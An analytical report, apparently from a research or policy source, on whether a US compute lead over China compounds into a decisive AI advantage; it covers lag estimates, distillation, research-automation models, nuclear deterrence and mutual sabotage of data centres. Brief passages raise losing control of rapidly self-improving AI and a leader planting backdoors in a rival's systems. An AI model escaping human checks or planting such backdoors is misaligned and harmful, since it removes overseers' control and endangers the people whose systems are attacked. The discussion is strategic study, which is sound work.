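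The choice of ratio affects how much distillation has to explain. ChinaTalk's count of all the compute China can use implies a ratio of five to one. At that ratio, the formula alone gives a lag of seven months, which matches Epoch AI's average and leaves no difference for distillation to explain.

### Whether the record supports the formula

At least three explanations fit a lag of six or seven months. The relevant ratio may be five to one, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year and little benefit from distillation. It may be 16 to one, with the same growth and a fourfold saving from distillation, which gives about six months. Or it may be 16 to one with effective compute growing 300-fold a year, based on MIRI's estimate of software progress, which also gives about six months. For ratios from five to 16 and annual growth from fivefold to thirtyfold, the formula gives a lag of six to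 21 months before any allowance for distillation.

AI Futures expected a lag of only three to six months at a national ratio of five to one, because it compared the largest single projects, where the American lead in its scenario is at most two to one. The formula gives a lag of two or three months for a two-to-one ratio. The forecast was close to what happened in 2026, but China had not pooled its compute as the scenario assumed, so the forecast may have been right for the wrong reason.

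The formula fits individual models poorly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The formula gives a lag of 12 months, but K2 Thinking was about seven months behind when it came out. That would fit IFP's account, in which distillation makes up about half of the lag. But xAI used roughly 120 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for K2 Thinking, which by the formula should have put Moonshot 21 months behind. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher than K2 Thinking, and it scored lower than GPT-5, which used less than a seventh as much compute as Grok 4.

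The American figures are speculative, and a single training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also cites an estimate of the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute used for post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on text. That share was about 5 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 per cent in late 2026. A laboratory's total compute may therefore predict its position better than the size of any one run. But the comparison with Grok 4 shows that how a company uses its compute can matter as much as the amount.

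The history of the lag doesn't follow the formula closely either. The lag fell from 14 months in the spring of 2024 to between four and eight on most measures in 2026. The American share of new AI compute has risen since 2024, which should have lengthened the lag if nothing else had changed. Faster progress would explain part of the fall. Chinese companies also rented more chips abroad and collected far more answers from American models, and the 14-month lag was partly due to most of them starting late on large language models.

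The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, explains the steady lag since early 2025 differently. Its *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant delay of a few months looks like the time between distilling an American model and releasing a Chinese one. If copying explains the lag, cutting the compute ratio from ten to one to five to one would hardly change it. But the lag would also stay constant if the two countries' compute grew at the same rate, so its steadiness is weak evidence for copying. The data also contain few independent observations. Epoch AI calculated a gap for every day since 2023, but the Chinese side of the comparison changes only when a new model sets a record.

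The crackdown on distillation could provide a better test. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the safeguards hold, the lag should grow from about six months towards 13 over the next few generations of models. If the true ratio is nearer five to one and distillation adds little, the lag should stay around seven months. The result will be harder to interpret because Washington restricted rented chips at about the same time, which should lengthen the lag in either case.

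## Whether three times the compute makes research three times as fast

The conversion from ratios to months assumed that both sides' algorithms improve at the same rate. If the side with more chips also finds improvements faster, its lead can keep growing even when the ratio of chips stays the same.

### Research with a human staff

AI research needs labour, to think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and it needs compute to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a CES production function, a standard formula in economics whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution:

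research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra chips without extra people add nothing. When it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits the pace of research. When it is above one, a laboratory short of chips can make up for the shortage with more people, who might choose and design their experiments more carefully.

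Suppose a laboratory spends equally on staff and compute, and then gets more compute but keeps the same staff.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 3 times the compute | With 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 2.6 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Perfect substitutes | 2 | 5.5 |

Tripling the compute at most doubles the effort here, because labour made up half of it to begin with. The more a laboratory's research depends on chips, the closer the gain gets to threefold. With OpenAI's six-to-one split between compute and labour and an elasticity of one, three times the compute would give 2.6 times the effort.

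Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the leading laboratories have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If speed rises as a fixed power of compute, that guess implies that three times the compute would make the programme about 2.2 times as fast. The guess was offhand and covers the whole programme, which trains products as well as doing research, but the researcher would have noticed a shortage of compute.

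### When AI systems supply the labour

Automated researchers run on chips, so a laboratory with three times its rival's compute can have three times the labour as well as three times the experiments. If both laboratories are fully automated and divide their compute in the same way, the formula gives the larger one three times the research effort, whatever the elasticity is.

But three times the effort does not have to mean three times the speed. Researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with an exponent:

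rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms found so far, θ is a constant, and φ describes whether further improvements get easier or harder to find. The exponent λ sets the penalty for parallel work. When λ is 1 there is no penalty, and when it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort.

Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers. Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses roughly 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000, assuming that the penalty gets worse as the staff grows. The table below uses both values, one in between, and the case without a penalty.

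| Exponent λ | Leader's speed at 3 to one | Rival's lag after a year | Leader's speed at 10 to one | Rival's lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 3 months | 2.0 times | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 5 months | 3.2 times | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 6 months | 5.0 times | 10 months |
| 1 | 3 times | 8 months | 10 times | 11 months |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that AI systems do all the research, that both sides start with the same algorithms, that each side's compute stays constant, and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. With an exponent of 0.5, the rival ends the year where the leader was after seven months, so it is five months behind. It would need almost nine more months at its own speed to reach the point the leader had reached by the end of the year. After two years, it would be ten months behind.

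On these assumptions, the lag in months is the same whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because both sides make the same discoveries in the same order and the leader makes them 1.7 times as fast. If progress is speeding up, though, the five-month lag amounts to more progress.

The rival's growing lag in algorithms adds to the leader's advantage in hardware. If the rival's algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a leader moving 1.7 times as fast makes its own 6.7 times as efficient. After that year, a three-to-one ratio in chips becomes a 6.7-to-one ratio in effective compute. The ratio would be 4.6 to one with an exponent of 0.3, and 10.7 to one with an exponent of 0.7.

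Leaks limit this advantage. If every improvement reaches the rival after six months, the leader's speed affects only how soon the lag in algorithms reaches six months, which would take about 21 months with an exponent of 0.3 and 11 months with 0.7. Speeding up would still help the leader, because six months of its work would contain more progress than before. Automation may also close one route by which ideas spread. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that automated researchers presumably won't leave a laboratory to start a competitor.

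For research speed, the relevant compute ratio is between separate research efforts rather than between countries. If three American laboratories each had as much compute as the one Chinese project and kept their methods secret, they would duplicate many of each other's discoveries, and none would move faster than the Chinese project. A national lead of three to one speeds up research only if one laboratory has most of the extra compute or the laboratories share what they find.

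### The limit on parallel work

A constant exponent may still overstate the leader's advantage. It implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell considers implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

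AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run faster. A million AI researchers also need a million useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelisation technology" and gives the example of the software Anthropic has developed for coordinating teams of agents.

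If both countries had more AI researchers than they could organise, the one with three times as many would gain little or nothing from the extras. It would do better to use its chips to run each researcher faster or make each one more capable.

AIs doing research could be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-off increase in how many can work together. But copies of a model tend to share its blind spots. He suspects that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He doesn't claim to know how strong this limit is, and says researchers have barely studied it.

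### While people still do part of the research

Research in 2026 is somewhere between the two cases, because AI systems do some tasks and people do the rest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models this by splitting research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. The tasks are complements, so output on the ones AI can do is worth little if the others fall behind. The usual approach instead adds up researchers by their output. Tadepalli finds its implication implausible, because it means that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

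Suppose two laboratories have the same human staff and the same AI model. The follower runs AI systems that do as much work as ten times its staff, and the leader, with three times the compute, runs three times as many. With Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, the leader's research capacity is 17 per cent higher if AI can do half of the tasks and 2.6 times as high if it can do nine-tenths. A ten-to-one lead would give 28 per cent more capacity in the first case and 6.2 times as much in the second.

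The value of extra AI labour therefore rises steeply in the last stages of automation, which is one reason to doubt that a lead in chips is already compounding through AI labour. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, which a leader can already run on its extra chips.

### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by shifting more of their spending to compute, which suggests that the two inputs are substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

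The second version of the estimate gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that labour and experiments can't replace each other at all. The result differs from the first because Whitfill and Wu here count the second input as experiments near the size of the newest models instead of raw compute. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to researchers. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't replace them.

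The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Some results do carry over from small models to large ones, but a researcher could hardly have learned how to train a reasoning model by experimenting on GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu note that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the first result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This is some evidence for the second version.

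Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A different fixed proportion would give the same elasticity, but if the proportion changed over the years, as it may well have, both estimates could be wrong, and the second one badly. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and pay websites.

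If the second version is right, a leader can't use its whole compute advantage both to train larger models and to run more experiments. Suppose it has three times its rival's compute and trains models three times as large. Each experiment near that size also takes three times as much compute, so the leader can run no more of them than its rival. It has better models but does not do research any faster. To run three times as many experiments, it would have to keep its models as small as its rival's.

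A three-to-one compute lead could also have more than a threefold effect, because some algorithms work better at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that methods for the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In a deliberately extreme version of the paper's model, a developer can benefit from better algorithms only up to a limit set by its training compute. Once both sides have more good algorithms than they can use, a three-to-one lead in training compute has the effect of a nine-to-one lead.

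### What researchers expect from more labour

Researchers can also study the two inputs by imagining a huge increase in labour and asking what would hold research back. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 in which five current and former employees of leading AI companies considered such a case. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. Compute for training and experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on separate chips.

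| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 times, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Forethought summarises the researchers' answers as a speed-up of between two and 20 times. If every tripling of labour had the same effect, each would speed up progress by only 12 to 62 per cent. Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main obstacle, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

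The five interviewees disagreed most about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. One thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would save 5 per cent, and another thought it would make them ten times as fast. Estimates of the gain from removing all bugs ranged from 5 per cent to five times. The sample was small and probably optimistic, as Forethought acknowledges. The interviewers knew all five people professionally and spoke to them before coding agents were in wide use. Still, none of them expected a gain close to 30-fold, let alone 900-fold.

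Greenblatt reaches a similar figure by a different method, comparing three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, who work for a year with ten million H100s. SlowCorp has only 800, none better than today's median, who work for one week with 500 million H100s, so the total compute is almost the same. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers working at fifty times human speed, which improves on NormalCorp's workforce about as much as NormalCorp's improves on SlowCorp's. He argues that if having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, having more and faster ones should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times.

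The argument is useful against people who say that chips already limit everything, because they have to explain why research would reach that limit at exactly the speed and number of today's human researchers. But it assumes that gains and losses are symmetric, and they may not be. A farmer loses most of the wheat with too little water but gains hardly any from a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt replies that AI research has no such natural balance, because its compute grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom, and the added compute kept being useful.

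One reader objected that research is limited by the number of experiments near the frontier, which did not grow in those years because the models grew along with the compute. Greenblatt suggested that an automated company could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean training with a thousand times less compute, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The reader thought the plan plausible but doubted that researchers could learn everything they need to know from small models.

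Both exercises consider extra labour with about the same compute for experiments, so their results don't apply directly to a compute ratio between two countries. If China and the United States both automated AI research, both would get much of this speed-up. The American advantage would be whatever further speed-up its additional chips provided.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The clearest signs of acceleration are in programming, though more code means faster research only if writing code was holding research back. Epoch AI finds that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and a METR survey in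 which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to two times as productive.

Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how valuable the company thinks AI labour has become, although the initial share may have been very small.

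Cunningham and colleagues ask whether these gains are large enough to feed on themselves. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability

They put the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's capability index. The middle number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent.

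Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to that 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

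Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true gain even smaller. But the average may hide a recent rise, since early chatbots hardly helped with research and each new model may help more than the last. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part and that the evidence can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' paper is not independent of the others discussed here, because Trammell, Whitfill and Wu are among its nine authors.

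Tadepalli comes closer to predicting self-sustaining acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to gain the ability to do new research tasks fast enough, and the compute it needs for tasks it can already do has to fall fast enough. The second condition is harder to meet. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, when slightly more than 2 would be enough. That is a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists other estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure mainly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves.

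Suppose again that AI does all the research and nothing leaks. By Tadepalli's equations, if this return, r, is below one, three times the compute can make the leader's algorithms at most 3^(r/(1−r)) times as efficient as its rival's. The limit is three times at a return of 0.5 and 27 times at 0.75. If the return is one or more, there is no limit. With a return below one and a fixed amount of compute, the rival can fall further behind in months while the efficiency gap hardly changes, because each month brings less progress.

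Even if AI starts to accelerate research, the acceleration may stop early. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. Rapid gains in such areas would help the leader for a while, but its rival could catch up once the easy improvements ran out.

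### Signs that a lead is compounding

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a useful test for a single developer. Each AI system should help to produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this should continue over several generations. A single large jump would not be enough, and neither would faster progress alone, because companies have also been adding staff and chips rapidly.

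The most informative figure a laboratory could publish is how quickly its algorithmic efficiency improves relative to its research spending. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 24 per cent for everything else combined. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The share of code that AI writes is much less informative.

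Experiments could measure the penalty for parallel work directly. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. If tripling the number of agents made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the exponent would be about 0.3. A laboratory could also randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams receive, though this would be expensive. Asking research managers what they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both would be cheaper but less reliable.

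Between countries, compounding would show up as a lag that keeps growing while the compute ratio stays roughly the same. In the illustration, a three-to-one lead adds three to eight months to the lag every year, depending on the penalty for parallel work. A single increase could have other causes. For instance, if American companies stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models, the lag would probably jump and then level off. The lag would be much harder to explain without compounding if it grew year after year while the gap in algorithmic efficiency widened and what the rival could copy stayed the same.

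## Whether a lead of months is decisive

A lead in AI is decisive only if a country can use it to impose outcomes that its rival can neither prevent nor deter. A country can be months ahead and still be unable to do this. Chinese laboratories had no model to match Claude Mythos Preview for most of 2026, yet the United States could not dictate terms to China.

Some papers define a decisive advantage more strictly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates a monopoly on power from dominance below the nuclear level, where the leader wins any conflict in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. A state that could shut down its rival's ports and power grid but couldn't find the rival's nuclear-armed submarines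 might have dominance below the nuclear level, but it would still have to fear retaliation.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), treats deterrence separately from the resources that support national power. The distinction is useful here because AI could greatly increase a country's resources while leaving its rival's deterrent intact.

### Why months might be enough

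Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country with superintelligence, he argues, could put billions of automated scientists to work on weapons and make decades of military progress in a few years.

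Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

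He thinks a lead of mere months could be enough only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. For that to happen, several things would have to be true:

- The leader's research speeds up sharply, well before the follower's does.
- The follower can't steal the leader's model or copy its methods in time.
- The leader can turn its discoveries into working weapons or crippling cyberattacks before the lead runs out.
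- Those weapons or attacks stop almost every nuclear missile the follower could fire back.
- The follower doesn't attack first, and the leader keeps control of its own AI.

Only the first has any supporting evidence so far, and that evidence is mixed. Aschenbrenner himself doubts the second under current conditions, because he thinks American laboratories are so poorly protected that China could easily steal their main algorithmic secrets. He thinks a person could explain those secrets in an hour-long call.

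Anthropic makes a more modest claim. It describes an ongoing contest over the rules and norms for AI, with no point at which one side has finally won. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match that year's new capabilities until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects this lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It also expects armed forces to field new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years", which would let them use even a short lead.

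Anthropic's argument requires the United States to cut off most smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation, and its government and armed forces to adopt new models quickly. It doesn't require anyone to neutralise nuclear weapons, but the lead would have to become much longer than it is now. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of 15 to one, and a 24-month lead requires 225 to one. A three-to-one ratio gives a lead of about five months, so Anthropic's upper figure depends on the lead compounding.

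### Deterrence and catching up

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead of months could be decisive. A state can deter a much stronger one if even a few of its missiles would survive an attack and could be fired back. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. At that rate, three missiles would get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads they could destroy three cities.

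Political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he thinks states could thwart a disarming attack with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and suggest that people guessing at a superintelligence's abilities may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

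Nobody can settle with evidence whether a lead of months is decisive, because no superintelligence exists. But uncertainty favours the follower, which only has to leave the leader in some doubt that an attack would destroy the follower's missiles. The leader would have to be almost sure of destroying them before it dared to attack, and it could not test the attack beforehand.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later. The monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* examines how well this comparison fits superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States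 had few bombs at first and because a bomb can't design a better one, as a superintelligence might.

A follower may also need much less than equality to defend itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a follower only a few months behind may be close enough. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been too slow to make a sudden, large increase in their number likely.

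Theft could end a lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They think companies are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. A follower that stole the leader's finished model would still need enough chips and skilled staff to use it, but it wouldn't have to wait until it could train its own.

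A rapid intelligence explosion might not produce a winner, because a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its most powerful AI systems. The faster those systems improve, the less time people have to check them, so the process that could create a lead most quickly also makes it more likely that nobody controls them.

### Whether a threatened rival would act first

If a lead were about to become decisive, the follower would have good reason to attack while it still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build a strategy on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would race to superintelligence.

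Data centres are large and hard to hide, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that Iran has already targeted some with drones. Destroying enough of them to erase a lead is harder. The follower would have to destroy two-thirds of the leader's compute to reduce a three-to-one lead to parity, and nine-tenths if the lead were ten to one. Destroying much less could be enough if the leader had put its most advanced work in one or two places.

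In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage is comparable to nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which step should trigger an attack. A state might hide its project or spread it over many sites, and it could rebuild after a strike. The threat of sabotage may also not be credible. They note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might have to risk nuclear war to prevent a domination that might never come.

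Someone who worked on the MAIM paper replied under their article that states could spell out their red lines, one of which would be thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. They expected such an effort to take months and to be visible to rivals, who could then disrupt it. However, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in the summer of 2026, though people still supervised them. A foreign government would no longer learn much from the number of agents. It would have to know how much human help they were getting, which is much harder to see from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection.

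Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any superpower would try to stop its rival from gaining an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so they should agree on measures that make sabotage less dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could delay progress but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually reduce the need for huge data centres.

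Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. They also warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

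Even an unreliable threat of sabotage weakens the case that a lead of months is decisive, because the more decisive the lead looks, the more reason the follower has to attack it. The leader is most likely to succeed if its rival doesn't understand what is happening until it is too late, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

### The three-to-one rule of combat

Long before anyone applied a three-to-one ratio to chips, military planners had a well-known rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. Western analysts used it to judge whether the Soviet Union and its allies could overrun NATO in central Europe. In 1988 and 1989, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein debated the rule in the journal *International Security*.

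Mearsheimer defended the three-to-one rule as a rough guide to individual battles between forces of similar quality. An attacker with a smaller advantage along the whole front could still win by concentrating its forces at a few points, so he thought NATO's task was to prevent that. Epstein replied that the historical record did not support the rule, because attackers had often won with less. He also argued that a count of forces before a battle could not predict its course. He preferred a model that calculated each side's losses day by day and allowed the defender to give up ground.

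Analysts in this debate converted tanks, guns and other weapons into "armoured division equivalents", a unit that left out training, leadership, supply and surprise. H100-equivalents have the same weakness. Such counts could mislead badly. The coalition won the Gulf War, yet Aschenbrenner notes that it barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, when attacking a dug-in army would normally take three or five times as many troops.

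Clancy and Naugle propose a measure of national AI power that partly avoids this problem. It considers both a country's total compute and the number of frontier models it has in each generation. They compare this to air power, where a small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger second-generation fleet. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a ten-to-one compute lead is worth between half a generation and a full generation of models. A three-to-one lead would then be worth about a quarter to half a generation, which is small compared with the three generations between those fighters.

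The military rule doesn't show how much compute is enough, because it applies to forces that destroy one another and to a defender who gains from prepared positions. One country's chips don't destroy another's, and prepared positions have no known equivalent in AI. A rival can also copy a model, which it can't do with an armoured division. Historians can check the military rule against hundreds of battles, but nobody has yet won or lost a war because of AI compute. Mearsheimer's point about concentration does apply to each country's largest AI project.

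### Five months and twelve months

The value of a lead depends on how fast a country can use it. The table compares a five-month lead, roughly what a three-to-one compute advantage gives, with a twelve-month lead.

| Use and assumption | Five months | Twelve months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws at 20 times the 2025 rate | 8 years' worth of fixes | 20 years' worth | One month of evidence, extrapolated |
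| Military research at ten times normal speed | 4 years' extra progress | 9 years' extra progress | Conjecture |
| Speed of military research needed for a 20-year gap | 49 times normal | 21 times normal | Arithmetic |
| Economy growing 6% a year instead of 3% | 1% larger | 3% larger | Conjecture |
| Economy growing 30% a year instead of 3% | 10% larger | 26% larger | Conjecture |

Fixing software flaws is the only one of these uses with direct evidence, which comes from Firefox's month with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many bugs that month as their monthly average for 2025. That rate would probably fall once they had found the easier bugs, and other organisations may be slower. Even so, five months is long enough for a well-run software company to fix many of its flaws before a rival has a similar model. Twelve months would help hospitals, utilities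 and others that install updates late.

The leader could also use those months to break into its rival's systems and leave backdoors that might outlast the lead. These could be a serious advantage in a crisis. But the rival could disconnect or rebuild its systems, and it could retaliate with weapons that don't depend on them. How well a country could do any of this under a large AI-assisted attack is conjecture.

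For weapons, the value of a lead of months depends largely on whether the new capability is software or hardware. Anthropic's estimate of weeks is plausible for a better targeting program on drones an army already has, though Anthropic gives no measured case. A new aircraft or submarine takes much longer. The F-35 fighter took almost 14 years from its development contract in 2001 to its first combat-ready squadron in 2015. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but a country would still have to test the weapon, build the factories and train the crews. In five months it could probably improve existing weapons, and in twelve it might also build large numbers of simple drones.

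The nine years of extra progress in the table would be less than half the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, and the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them. The table also assumes that each country speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough to do the research. If both sped up on the same date, perhaps because the follower was using the leader's models, the lag would shrink by the same factor as research sped up. With research at ten times its ordinary pace, a three-to-one lead in compute would put the leader only 15 days ahead, which is equivalent to five months of ordinary progress. A short lead can therefore become decisive only if the leader accelerates alone for a while.

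Economic growth is the slowest route to power over a rival. Even with growth of 30 per cent a year, which no large economy has sustained, a five-month head start would make the leader only a tenth richer relative to the follower than it would otherwise have been. The American economy is already more than 50 per cent larger than China's at market exchange rates, but the United States can't dictate to China. Aschenbrenner forecasts that faster growth would leave a rival far behind within a decade, but this would require the leader to keep growing faster for years after the follower has similar AI.

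### Spending a lead on caution

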